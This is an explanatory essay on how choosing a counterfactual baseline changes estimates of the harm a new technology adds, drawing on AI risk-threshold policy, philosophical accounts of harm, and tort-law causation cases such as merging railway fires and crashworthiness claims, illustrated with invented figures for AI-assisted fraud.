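# Counterfactual baselines for attributing incremental harm from new technologies

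## What a baseline is and how it changes the answer

A baseline is the real or hypothetical state of affairs with which people compare an outcome to find what an act, event or technology added to it. Medical researchers use one when they compare patients who took a drug with patients who did not. Courts use one when they ask whether an injury would have happened without the defendant's conduct. Choosing a baseline becomes hard when a new technology adds to a danger that people already faced. For example, swindlers used letters and telephone calls long before they had AI models. If fraud rises after a model capable of writing such letters or making such calls comes out, some of the rise may come from that model, some from a competing model and some from causes unrelated to AI.

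### Harm, risk and the formula

Many philosophers define harm relative to a baseline. In *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, Immerman surveys accounts on which an act or event harms someone if it leaves them worse off than in some contrast case, which Immerman calls the "baseline". These accounts also cover harm that no person causes, such as when a falling branch injures someone's shoulder.

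Risk concerns harm that may or may not happen. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define it as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. A common way to combine the two is to multiply them, so that a 1 in 10 chance of losing $1,000 counts the same as a 1 in 100 chance of losing $10,000. Total risk is the whole risk that people face, whatever its sources. Incremental risk is the part that a technology adds:

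*incremental risk = risk with the technology − risk in the baseline*

AI policy documents usually call the increment "marginal risk" and the total "absolute risk". *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) uses these terms and argues that marginal risk is generally easier to measure. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so any estimate of absolute risk is unreliable, but comparing two situations can still be informative.

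The increment is negative when a technology makes people safer, and it equals the total harm when the danger did not exist before. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure that first uses historical frequencies, case studies and expert opinion to estimate the risk in a scenario without language models, then estimates how much risk the models add. The procedure is different for scenarios in which AI systems escape human control, because those have no earlier version to use as a baseline.

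People do this subtraction either to assign responsibility for harm that has already happened, as when a victim sues, or to decide beforehand whether an added risk is acceptable, as when a company considers releasing a model. In the first case the outcome is known and only the baseline has to be estimated, while in the second both have to be forecast. The two purposes also call for different baselines.

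### Four answers from one set of figures

In an invented example, a country had 200 successful frauds last year. This year two firms, A and B, each released an AI tool that fraudsters found useful, and the country had 260 frauds. There would have been 220 with neither tool, because fraud was growing anyway, and 250 with either tool alone. If firm A had released its tool with reasonable safeguards (measures that make a tool harder to misuse) and firm B had done exactly what it did, there would have been 253.

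How many frauds did firm A add?

| Baseline | Frauds in the baseline | Difference from 260 | Question that the difference answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 200 | 60 | How much has fraud grown? |
| This year with neither tool | 220 | 40 | How much did the AI tools add? |
| This year with only firm B's tool | 250 | 10 | What did firm A's release change, given that firm B's tool was out? |
| This year with firm B's tool and a careful release by firm A | 253 | 7 | What did firm A's lack of safeguards add? |

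The arithmetic is correct in every row. Real disputes are harder because nobody can observe the hypothetical worlds, and even the actual count may be missing. Bengio and colleagues find that the use of AI for scams and fraud is well documented, but that systematic data on its frequency and severity are limited. Counting frauds also leaves out how severe each one is. If the tools made frauds larger as well as more frequent, the same subtractions in dollars would give different proportions.

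The 60 is plainly wrong as a measure of what firm A did, although its baseline, last year's 200 frauds, is the only one in the table that anyone could have counted. Immerman shows why with a patient whose disease is getting steadily worse. A doctor gives a treatment that slows the decline, but the patient is still worse off after the treatment than before it. A before-and-after comparison therefore classes the treatment as a harm, although it helped. Immerman concludes that a good baseline holds external factors, such as the progress of the disease, constant, as a medical trial does by comparing treated patients with untreated ones. In the fraud case, the external factor is the growth that would have happened anyway, which accounts for 20 of the 60.

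Subtracting that growth leaves 40 frauds, the combined effect of both tools. Firm A's tool would have added 30 in a world without firm B's. Attributing all 40 to firm A therefore blames it for part of what firm B did. The figure of 40 is more useful to a legislature studying the effect of AI tools on fraud than to a court judging one firm. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* names the two kinds of comparison. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, here the world with 220 frauds. A post-AI baseline includes the AI models already available, here the world with 250.

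The figure of 10 measures the effect of firm A's decision to release, with everything else held fixed. The but-for test uses the same comparison, treating conduct as a cause of harm only if the harm would not have happened without it.

The 7 counts only the frauds that came from releasing the tool without safeguards. Even a careful release would have added 3 frauds to the 250, so the other 3 of the 10 came from releasing the tool at all. Immerman discusses a baseline of this type, the moral minimum, in which the agent meets every obligation and does nothing more. Its weakness is that someone has to decide what the obligations are. A stricter standard for reasonable safeguards would lower the 253 and raise the 7, with no change in what firm A did.

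### Whether one baseline is the right one

Philosophers disagree about whether "did this act harm that person?" has a single answer. The most popular account compares what happened with what would have happened if the agent had not done the act. But the agent might have done something worse instead. In a case that Immerman discusses, an angry man chokes a philosopher, and only his anger-management training has kept him from dismembering his victim. On the popular account the choking did no harm, which is absurd. A firm could similarly argue that it would otherwise have shipped a more dangerous version of its tool. Immerman proposes comparing the act with something neutral, and thinks the best candidate is the agent doing nothing to the person at all. For firm A, this baseline gives the 10.

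However, doing nothing is not always an innocent alternative. In *Some Acts Really Harm*, Eggleston (2025) describes a case from Alastair Norcross's *Morality by Degrees* (2020). A scientist is about to inflict extreme pain on a victim and hands a visitor a panel of 100 buttons. If the visitor presses none, the victim suffers the maximum pain. Button 99 reduces the pain very slightly, each lower number reduces it further, and button 0 prevents it entirely. The visitor presses 99. Compared with doing nothing, the visitor has helped the victim. Norcross thinks it obvious that the visitor has done harm, because the visitor could have pressed button 0, but Eggleston rejects that verdict.

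Norcross concludes that the basic facts about harm are all comparisons, in which an act leaves someone worse off than one alternative would have and better off than another. Which alternative counts depends on the conversation. Suppose a father wills half his estate to a son who deserves none of it but would have inherited all of it without a will. It can be true that the will harmed the son when people are discussing his plans to invest the whole estate, and true that it benefited him when they are discussing his neglect of his father. Eggleston objects that a speaker could then correctly say both that yesterday's statement calling an act harmful was true and that the act was not harmful. Eggleston argues that tort law (the law of compensation for injuries) and ordinary morality need a definite answer.

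The statement "ten more frauds than with firm B's tool alone" is true on either view because it names its baseline. The two views differ only on whether one of the four numbers deserves to be called *the* harm that firm A did. Norcross is persuasive about how people talk, but Eggleston is right about courts. If a court let each side pick the alternative, the victims would argue for 60 and the firm for 7, and the court would still need a rule for choosing between them.

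### Deciding beforehand

A decision about a future release needs a limit as well as a baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk thresholds as limits on how much estimated risk is acceptable, and draws on industries that have used them for decades. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

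Where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues think that a threshold should usually refer to the increase in risk, not the total. Someone then has to estimate the existing risk before setting the threshold. Suppose a regulator in the invented country permits a tool only if it adds no more than 20 frauds a year, and all the forecasts are accurate. Firm A's tool fails if the regulator compares the expected outcome with last year or with a world without AI tools, but passes if the comparison is with firm B's tool alone.

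Koessler and colleagues favor setting thresholds in advance because companies have strong incentives to argue, after seeing the risk estimates, that the risk is acceptable. The same reasoning applies to the baseline, since a company that chooses one after seeing the forecasts will choose whichever lets it proceed. Committing in advance does not remove the incentive altogether because, as they concede, a firm threshold also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates.

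The careful-release increment of 7 is the number of frauds the safeguards would prevent. The regulator can't use it to decide whether the tool should be released, even though it is below the limit of 20, because the baseline already includes a version of the tool. It is relevant to a rule that many industries apply alongside fixed limits, which is to keep reducing a risk until the cost of further reduction is grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

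### Absolute and relative increases

A threshold on an increase should state the increase in absolute terms because, as Koessler and colleagues explain, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. In a country with 100,000 deaths a year from heart attacks and 20 from shark attacks, the first rise would mean 5,000 more deaths a year and the second would mean one.

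Percentages have another drawback when the baseline changes. Ten extra frauds are a 5% increase on a baseline of 200 but a 4% increase on a baseline of 250. As earlier tools raise the number of frauds, a new tool that causes ten more looks less harmful in percentage terms. For probabilities, the absolute change is measured in percentage points. A rise in the yearly chance of an attack from 1% to 2% is an increase of one percentage point, although it is also a doubling.

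In the AI policy literature, "absolute risk" means total risk, whereas an increase "in absolute terms" means only the added risk, stated as a number of cases or percentage points. An absolute figure also needs a time period. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might suit companies' planning, but point out that developing a biological weapon can take several years, in which case a 12-month figure would not include it.

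### Why the baseline is unclear for AI

Koessler and colleagues write about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Because the frontier moves as models improve, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by capability, with no fixed threshold for training computation. Legislators tend to prefer a numerical threshold. California's SB 53, according to the Center for Data Innovation, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and New York adopted California's language in March 2026.

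Some models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters and run them. Bengio and colleagues note that developers cannot recall such a model and that users can remove its safeguards more easily than those of a closed one. Once released, an open-weight model therefore becomes part of the baseline for judging later models. The lag behind the leading closed models can be short. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that two leading open-weight models of 2026 performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, though this result covers only cyber skills.

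Koessler and colleagues warn that, for many risks from AI, it is unclear whether the baseline should include current AI systems and, if so, whether to count the company's own earlier systems or only those of its competitors. It is also unclear whether to count systems that competitors have yet to release. Suppose firm A must decide in January whether to release a tool, and expects firm B to release its own in March. Firm A's tool adds 30 frauds over the year if the baseline is today's world, but 10 if the baseline is the world firm A expects. Koessler and colleagues fear that if every company uses the expected world as its baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. They ask for a clear definition of the relevant baseline. Two years later, in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found that developers were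 still using several different baselines.

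## Harm that would have happened anyway

A court judging firm A would probably start with a figure near 10, because the ordinary legal test of causation compares what happened with what would have happened without the defendant's conduct, all else unchanged. This test gives sensible answers in most cases, but it fails when a second cause would have done the same damage, as firm B's tool would have for some of the frauds.

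### The but-for test

A draft of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, part of an influential series of summaries of American law by judges, lawyers and academics, makes the but-for test the standard for factual causation. The plaintiff has to show that, more likely than not, the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct.

The court removes only the wrongful part of the conduct. If a speeding driver hits a child, the court compares what happened with the same trip at a lawful speed, not with no trip at all. The test attributes 10 frauds to firm A if it was wrong to release the tool at all, and 7 if the only wrong was leaving out the safeguards.

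An act can pass the test without being the only cause. Open Casebook's *Causation in Fact* describes a case in which Sharon Cannon, who was drunk, ran a stop sign and hit a car carrying Julie Holmgren. Cannon's insurer refused to admit that running the stop sign had caused the collision, because the cause might have been drinking, inattention or speed. The trial judge penalized the insurer, and the insurer's doubts did not persuade the appeals court. Running the stop sign, drinking, inattention and speed may all have been necessary for the crash, and if so, all were causes.

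The philosophical counterpart of the but-for test is the popular account of harm that Immerman discusses, which *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) calls the counterfactual comparative account. The two tests can differ because a court looks at one injury, while under the philosophical account an act harms someone only if it leaves them worse off on balance. A surgeon who removes a tumor is a but-for cause of the scar, but the patient is better off overall.

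### Pre-emption and overdetermination

In cases of pre-emption, one cause produces an outcome that another would otherwise have produced. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, take an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley. Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him, so the counterfactual account implies that the heart attack did him no harm. Bradley thought problems like this were so serious that philosophers should replace the notion of harm with notions that don't have them.

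Overdetermination is different because both causes take effect. For example, two people acting independently shoot someone at the same moment, and either wound alone would have been fatal. The victim would still have died if only one of them had fired, so neither shot passes the but-for test.

The fraud figures also include some overdetermined cases. Suppose that the tools only added frauds and that no fraud needed both. Then 10 of the 40 extra frauds depended on firm A's tool, 10 depended on firm B's, and 20 would have happened with either tool alone. The but-for test assigns 10 frauds to each firm and the other 20 to neither, although none of those 20 would have happened if neither tool had been released. Ten is still the correct measure of what firm A's release changed, but it is less convincing as a measure of what firm A should answer for.

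### Fires that merge

American courts faced this problem when sparks from locomotives set fire to farmland. Jacob Anderson claimed that an engine had started a fire in a bog near his land in Minnesota in August 1918. The fire smoldered until October 12, then flared up and burned his property. Great fires swept the northeast of the state that same day, and the railway produced evidence of other fires from the west and northwest. The trial judge told the jury that if the railway's fire had mingled with others, the railway was liable so long as its fire was a "material or substantial" element in the damage. The jury awarded Anderson $2,162.83.

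In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, S.P. & S.S.M.R. Co*, the railway relied on *Cook*, an earlier Wisconsin case, to argue on appeal that it owed nothing if nobody could be held responsible for the other fires and they would have destroyed the property by themselves. Lees (1920) rejected this argument for the Minnesota Supreme Court. If fires from two railways merge, each railway is liable for the whole loss, even though either fire alone would have caused it. Under *Cook*, a railway would escape liability merely because nobody knew who had started the other fire.

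The railway also blamed the drought and a wind that reached 76 miles an hour. Lees answered that neither could have burned anything without a fire. The wind acted together with the railway's fire, so that fire was still a but-for cause of the damage, whereas a second fire could have caused the same damage without the first.

*Anderson* is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. Lees relied partly on a state statute that made railways liable for fires from their engines even if they had not been careless, although he thought an earlier decision led to the same result without it. He also doubted that the evidence raised the question.

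Seven years later the Wisconsin court declined to apply *Cook* in *Kingston v. Chicago and North Western Railway*. Sparks from a locomotive had started a fire northeast of Kingston's property, and a second fire, of unknown origin, came from the northwest. The two merged 940 feet from the property and destroyed it. Either fire alone would have done the same. Owen (1927), writing for the court, held the railway liable for the entire loss. He reasoned that nobody could divide the damage between the fires, and that if each wrongdoer could plead the other's wrong as a defense, both would escape liability and the innocent owner would bear the loss.

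Owen added that the court was "not disposed to criticise" the rule excusing a wrongdoer whose fire unites with a natural one, such as one started by lightning. A raging forest fire might also swallow a small one and become the real cause. But the railway would have to prove such a defense, and it had not tried to. The northwest fire was small, about a day old and almost certainly of human origin, so the remark about lightning did not decide the case.

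The distinction between a second fire started by carelessness and one started by lightning makes sense if the baseline is a world in which nobody did wrong. If both fires were started carelessly, the property would have survived in that world, so wrongdoing caused the loss. If lightning started one of them, the property would have burned anyway, and full damages would leave the owner better off than if everyone had behaved well. The drawback is that the railway's liability depends on how the other fire started, even though the railway does the same thing in both cases.

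### The American rules today

Section 27 of the Third Restatement treats each of several acts as a factual cause of a physical harm if each, without the others, would have been a but-for cause of that harm at the same time. Sebok (2024), in *Damages*, reads the section as following *Anderson* even when the other cause is innocent, but it leaves open how much the wrongdoer must pay.

Section 12 of a later volume, on remedies, takes up the question of payment. Sebok described the rules in a draft of it:

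| | The other cause is also a wrong | The other cause is innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Both causes act at the same time | Both wrongdoers can be liable | The Institute takes no position |
| The other cause comes later | The first wrongdoer pays for the whole continuing loss | The first wrongdoer pays only for the loss before the innocent event |

Law professors Hasen and Laycock drafted the volume, and members of the American Law Institute (ALI) approved section 12 in 2023. *ALI approves the "Restatement of the Law Third, Torts: Remedies"* (2026) reports that the whole volume was approved in May 2026. Lawyers may cite the approved drafts as the ALI's position until the official text appears.

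Sebok objects to the lower row of the table. A basketball player has five years left on a contract that pays $1 million a year when a careless cyclist causes a career-ending injury. A year later, just before the trial, a doctor's malpractice does damage that would have ended the player's career anyway. The cyclist owes $5 million, but would owe only $1 million if a disease had done the same damage. Sebok cannot see why a later wrong should not reduce the cyclist's liability as much as a later disease would. One reply, from Owen, is that the doctor injured someone whose career was already over and so does not owe the other $4 million. If the cyclist did not owe it either, the player would bear that loss.

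The case on which the Institute takes no position could matter in practice. In *COVID-19 and the Problem of Multiple Sufficient Causes*, Kohn (2022) imagines Ellen, who has asthma and avoids unmasked contact but makes an exception for lunch with two colleagues. Both have the virus. One has no reason to suspect it, while the other knows and comes anyway. Ellen catches the virus and dies. If exposure to either colleague was enough to infect her, her estate's claim against the colleague who knew fails the but-for test but could succeed under *Anderson*. Kohn warns that if an innocent second cause excused defendants, they could avoid liability despite clear wrongdoing. She also notes that few modern cases apply *Anderson*, perhaps because investigators rarely find two truly simultaneous causes.

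Section 27 covers physical harm, not the financial loss that fraud causes. If a court applied its rule to fraud anyway, firm A would be a cause of 30 frauds: the 10 that depended on its tool and the 20 that either tool would have produced. If firm B's release was blameless, those 20 would fall in the table cell where the Institute takes no position.

### Wright's test

The judge in *Anderson* instructed the jury to decide whether the railway's fire was a "substantial" factor. Earlier Restatements adopted that phrase, but it gives a jury no method for telling which factors are substantial. Wright (2001), in *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, complains that it merges the factual question of whether the conduct contributed to the harm with the moral and legal question of how far responsibility for the harm should extend. The Third Restatement dropped the phrase. Garmisa (2021) reports that the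 highest court in Massachusetts followed, keeping the but-for test for most cases, including those with several alleged causes.

In 1985, Wright proposed the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test. Under this test, a condition is a cause of an outcome if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually existed and were together sufficient for the outcome, and the set would not have been sufficient without it.

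In *Kingston*, one such set contains the northeast fire, the dry ground between it and the property, and the fact that nobody was there to put it out. Together these were enough to destroy the property, but the rest of the set would not have been enough without the northeast fire, so that fire is a cause. The northwest fire is also a cause, because replacing the northeast fire with it gives a second sufficient set. This is true whether a person or lightning started the northwest fire. Under Wright's scheme, a rule that exempts the railway when its fire merges with a natural one has to be a rule about responsibility, because the railway's fire helped cause the loss either way.

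The test also gives the right answer in the Batman case, provided that the list of conditions is correct. A cannonball can kill only someone who is alive when it hits, and Batman was already dead, so the cannonball was never part of a set of conditions sufficient for his death. But whoever writes the list has to know this first, because the test can only organize existing causal knowledge.

One objection to Wright's test is that it counts conduct as a cause even if the conduct was neither necessary nor sufficient for the harm. Suppose three small fires reach a house, and any two of them are enough to burn it down. The house would have burned without the first fire, and the first fire alone would not have burned it. The first fire is still a cause under the test, because it and one other fire are together sufficient, and neither is sufficient alone. That verdict seems right for three fires,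 since the alternative is that none of them burned the house. It is harder to accept for one spark among thousands, and a court would then need to ask Wright's separate question about the extent of responsibility to keep liability reasonable.

### A formula for harm

Richens and colleagues turned the counterfactual account into a measure of how much harm an action does. They start with a causal model, a list of variables with equations that calculate each variable from its causes. Background factors, each with a probability, represent whatever the model leaves unexplained. To find out what would have happened, the user keeps the background factors as they were, changes the action and solves the equations again.

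The user must also choose a default action, meaning the action with which to compare the real one. The harm of taking action *a* in circumstances *x* with outcome *y* is then

*h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y′ | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}*

*ā* is the default action, *Y(ā)* is the outcome it would have produced, and *U* is how good an outcome is for the person affected. The sum includes every outcome *y′* that the default might have produced, each weighted by its probability given what actually happened. The *max* term counts only cases where the person would have been better off under the default, so a chance of benefit cannot cancel a chance of harm.

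Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover by themselves. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction. The survival rate is 80% with either treatment. In the model, three independent traits decide each patient's fate: half of the patients are robust enough to survive untreated, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. For every 100 patients, this gives:

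| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | 80 | 80 |
| Live, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have lived untreated | 0 | 10 |
| Die either way | 20 | 10 |

Survival counts as 1, death counts as 0, and no treatment is the default. A patient who died after treatment 2 had a 50% chance of being robust, so the harm in that case is 0.5. Since 20% of patients die, the expected harm of treatment 2 is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Everyone who dies after treatment 1 was not robust and would have died anyway, so its expected harm is zero. For both treatments, expected benefit minus expected harm is 0.3, which equals the rise in the survival rate from 50% to 80%.

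A trial that recorded only deaths and recoveries could not show a difference between the two treatments. The figure of 0.1 depends on the model's assumption that allergy and robustness are independent. With the same survival rates, the harm would be 0.2 if every allergic patient were robust and zero if none were. This is a serious limit for new technologies, because people seldom know their causal structure so well. The distinction still matters, because a net figure can understate harm. If firm A's tool had also helped banks to stop 15 frauds, a net increase of 10 would mean that it had made 25 others possible.

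Counting harm separately can also change a decision. In a model based on trials of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, Richens and colleagues found that a dose below the most effective one could reduce expected harm by 90% and the drug's effect by only 2%.

### Bob's golf clubs

The formula does not specify the default action, and the choice of default can determine whether an action counts as harmful. In another of Richens and colleagues' examples, Alice does not give Bob a set of golf clubs that he would have liked. If the default is that she keeps them, her action matches the default and the harm is zero. If Alice instead works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the natural default is that she hands the clubs over, and the harm is 1 on a scale where having clubs counts as 1 and not having them as 0. The equation linking Alice's action to Bob's clubs is the same in both versions.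 Her obligation differs, and it enters the calculation only through the default.

Cases of pre-emption also require a choice about which causal paths to count. Suppose Alice steals Bob's clubs a moment before Eve would have. If Alice had not stolen them, Eve would have, so Bob is no worse off than in a default where Alice does not steal. Richens and colleagues therefore also allow a path-specific measure, which leaves out chosen paths from the action to the outcome. If the calculation leaves out Alice's effect on Eve, Eve does nothing in the comparison world, just as she did in the actual one. Bob keeps his clubs in that world, so by this measure Alice's theft harmed him.

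Ignoring an action's effect on what other people do is not always right, though. Suppose Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who cannot otherwise stop her, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. The purpose of the shot was to change what Eve does. Richens and colleagues use the total measure here, under which Alice did no harm, and accept that people have to choose the measure that fits their question.

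### A rival definition

Beckers and colleagues think this leaves too much to the person building the model. They replace the default action with a default utility, a level of well-being the person could reasonably expect. On their definition, an action harms someone if the person ends up below that level and taking that action instead of some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one. A waiter who receives no tip is harmed in the United States, where the default includes a tip, but not in a European country where nobody expects one.

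The second condition uses a broader notion of cause than the but-for test. It lets us hold some facts at their actual values while changing the action. The cannonball did not kill Batman. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him. The definition therefore handles pre-emption without a separate choice of paths.

A default utility also repairs a problem with default actions. Suppose a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare reaction far worse than the original illness. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor did what the default required, so the formula gives zero harm. With a default utility, the patient's outcome falls below the default. Richens and colleagues reply that a default action is a point of comparison and need not be the right thing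 to do. Someone who wants to know what the drug did to the patient should compare it with no treatment.

They also argue that the broader notion of cause implies harm where there is none. An officer decides not to try to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy marksman would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried, and another shoots him because the officer does not. The soldier would have died whatever the officer did. But if we hold fixed that the first marksman did not fire, the soldier would have lived if the officer had attempted the rescue, so the officer harmed him on Beckers and colleagues' definition.

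Researchers also disagree about how to measure the amount of harm. *Quantifying Harm* (2022), a companion paper by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, bases its measure on the same notion of cause. Richens and colleagues object that this measure assigns treatment 1 a positive amount of harm, because some patients who die after it would have lived with treatment 2. Medical researchers would usually call treatment 1 less effective for those patients, not harmful to them. The formula with an openly stated default action is better for measuring the harm a technology adds across a population, because the reader can see the baseline and change it.

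Neither definition gives the same result as the law of merging fires. In a simple model with one variable for each fire, where the default is that the railway's engine throws no sparks, the other fire burns the property anyway, so Richens and colleagues' formula gives zero harm. The path-specific version gives the same result, because the railway's fire had no effect on the other one. The property survives only if both fires are absent, so Beckers and colleagues' definition makes the two fires together the cause of the loss and each fire only part of that cause. The rule that each fire-setter owes the full amount has to rest on Owen's argument that two wrongdoers should not both escape by blaming each other.

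## Dividing harm between an old risk and a new one

Owen made the railway in *Kingston* pay for the whole loss partly because nobody could say which fire had burned which part of the property. Many harms can be divided, though. If a court can tell how much of an injury the defendant added, it can make the defendant pay for only that part.

### Injuries that come in parts

Some diseases, such as the lung scarring called asbestosis, get worse with every further exposure. If two employers each supplied half of the asbestos dust that a worker breathed, a court can make each of them pay for half of the disability. More dust also makes mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, more likely, but it does not make the cancer more severe once it has started. Lord Phillips drew this distinction in the UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), a mesothelioma case. He noted that English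 judges divide the damages for diseases like asbestosis, even if the division is rough. In *Bonnington Castings v. Wardlaw* (1956), an employer had paid for all of a worker's lung disease although it was at fault for only some of the dust, but its lawyers had not asked for the damages to be divided.

The same subtraction applies to people who were already ill or injured. A defendant pays for making an existing condition worse, not for the condition itself. If a man has lost 20% of his hearing when he starts work at a noisy factory and 50% when he leaves, the factory owes damages for at most 30 percentage points. If he would have lost 5 of those points to age alone, it owes damages for 25, because the baseline is the course his hearing would have taken, not its state on his first day. The case of Immerman's patient with the worsening disease needed a moving baseline for the same reason.

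Tort law treats a hidden weakness differently if it had done no harm before the accident, because defendants must take their victims as they find them. Someone who carelessly knocks down a man with brittle bones pays for all his fractures, even if most people would only have been bruised.

### Cars that make a crash worse

In February 1964, a head-on collision in Michigan drove the steering mechanism of a Chevrolet Corvair into the head of its driver, Erling Larsen. In *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968), he argued that a better steering assembly would have left him unhurt or less badly hurt, though he did not claim that the car's design had caused the crash. General Motors replied that cars are not intended for collisions, so it had no duty to make them safer to crash in. The trial judge agreed, as a divided federal appeals court had in a similar case in 1966. The Eighth Circuit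 reversed the judgment, holding that because manufacturers can foresee crashes, they must take reasonable care to limit the injuries.

The baseline in such a case is the same crash in a carefully designed car. Larsen alleged that the steering shaft moved back much further in a Corvair than in cars whose designers had guarded against this. Those cars were evidence of what careful design could achieve. If all of them had been as bad as the Corvair, he would have needed different evidence, but the baseline would have been the same.

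*Polk v. Ford Motor Company* gives several names, including "enhanced injury" and "second collision", to the doctrine covering extra injuries that a product's design or construction causes during or after an accident with an independent cause. Suppose a crash would have done $30,000 of harm in a well-designed car but did $100,000 in a defective one. The manufacturer owes the extra $70,000 if the evidence can separate it from the $30,000. Often it can't, and the result then depends on which party had the burden of proving the division.

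Tort Report (2009) describes two approaches American courts have taken. Under the *Huddell* approach, the plaintiff must separate the injuries caused by the defect from those the crash would have caused anyway, and recovers nothing from the manufacturer if that is impossible. Under the *Fox-Mitchell* approach, the plaintiff need only prove that the defect was a substantial factor in making the harm worse than the crash alone would have made it. Section 16 of the Third Restatement's volume on products liability follows *Fox-Mitchell* on this point. Under that section, the manufacturer pays for the increase in harm if the evidence allows a separation, and otherwise is liable for all the harm. The Iowa Supreme Court (2009) adopted the section in a case against Hyundai.

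*Fox* and *Mitchell* conflict on joint liability, which lets a victim collect the whole sum from any one wrongdoer. *Fox* rejected joint liability in favor of dividing the damages, while *Mitchell* accepted it for indivisible injuries (Jabour, 2013). The jury in *Mitchell v. Volkswagenwerk AG* had divided the damages for a victim's paraplegia, but the appeals court ordered a new trial because paraplegia was indivisible and the evidence for any division was highly speculative.

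Section 16 can be harsh, since a defect that added $5,000 of harm could cost the manufacturer $100,000. Defenders of the rule usually reply that the plaintiff has already proved the defect made things worse, and that a manufacturer with engineers and crash tests can better determine how much worse. That is a good reason to make the manufacturer investigate, but it is less convincing when no investigation could settle the question, because the rule then only decides who bears the loss.

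### Harm that was already on its way

Sometimes the evidence shows that the victim was about to suffer another harm. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Elec. Co.* (1932), a 14-year-old boy sitting on a bridge girder about 19 feet up lost his balance and grabbed an electric wire to save himself. The wire normally carried no current in the daytime, but it did then, and the shock killed him. The company knew that boys climbed there, and the New Hampshire Supreme Court held that it owed them reasonable care even though they had no right to be on the girders.

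It also had to consider what the boy had lost. According to Casebriefs' summary of *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Elec. Co*, a jury must decide whether damages are available when the victim would have died or suffered serious injury anyway. If the fall would probably have killed him, the company owed nothing for his death, though it might owe damages for any conscious suffering from the shock. If he would have survived with serious injuries, the company owed only the value of his life in that injured condition. The current killed him in either case, but the fall reduced the value of the life he lost.

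*Jobling v. Associated Dairies* (1982) concerned the manager of a butcher's shop who slipped at work in 1973 through his employer's fault. The back injury halved his earning capacity. In 1976, before the trial, doctors found an unrelated spinal disease that ended his working life. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, made the employer pay for lost earnings only up to the onset of the disease. Courts routinely reduce damages for future earnings because illness or unemployment might have cut the earnings short anyway. The judges reasoned that once an illness has done so, a court should use that fact instead of an estimate.

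Under *Jobling*, the award depends on the date of the trial. If the case had been heard in 1975, the manager would have received damages for the rest of his expected career, with a modest reduction for the chance of illness. Waiting for the facts makes the baseline more accurate, but two people with the same injury from the same employer can then receive very different sums.

### Harm that appears only in statistics

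Victims of a new risk often cannot identify the injury it caused, as Larsen and the shop manager could, because the old risk produces the same harm. A tumor does not show whether the dust that caused it came from a factory or the street. *Restatement (Third) of Torts on General v. Specific Causation*, from Open Casebook, notes that the special problem with toxic substances is connecting the substance to a specific disease. Plaintiffs must still prove causation to the usual standard.

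The available evidence may then be a comparison of two groups. Epidemiologists, who study how disease is distributed in populations, divide the rate of disease among exposed people by the rate expected without the exposure. The result is the relative risk, *RR*. If the groups are the same size, with *N₁* cases among the exposed and *N₀* expected without the exposure, then *RR = N₁ / N₀*. The excess is *N₁ − N₀*, and its share of all the cases in the exposed group is

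*attributable fraction = (N₁ − N₀) / N₁ = 1 − 1/RR = (RR − 1) / RR*

In the fraud example, 260 frauds occurred with both tools, against 220 expected with neither. The relative risk is 260/220, or 1.18, and the attributable fraction is 40/260, or 15%. If the baseline includes firm B's tool, the relative risk of adding firm A's is 260/250, or 1.04, and the attributable fraction is 10/260, or 4%.

Courts treat the attributable fraction as the probability that the exposure caused a given victim's harm, provided that nothing else distinguishes that victim from the others. An ordinary plaintiff needs a probability above 50%, and the fraction exceeds one half only when the relative risk exceeds 2. If 220 frauds were expected without the tools, a victim could meet this standard only if more than 440 occurred. If 260 occurred, every victim would lose, even though the tools caused 40 of the frauds.

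### What the excess leaves out

That argument holds only if the tools prevented no frauds. The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland pointed out in the late 1980s that we can't tell from an excess of cases how many cases an exposure caused. Suppose the tools caused 70 frauds and prevented 30 others, perhaps by helping banks to spot scams. The total is still 220 − 30 + 70 = 260, and the excess is still 40. But the tools caused 70 of the 260 frauds, which is 27% rather than 15%.

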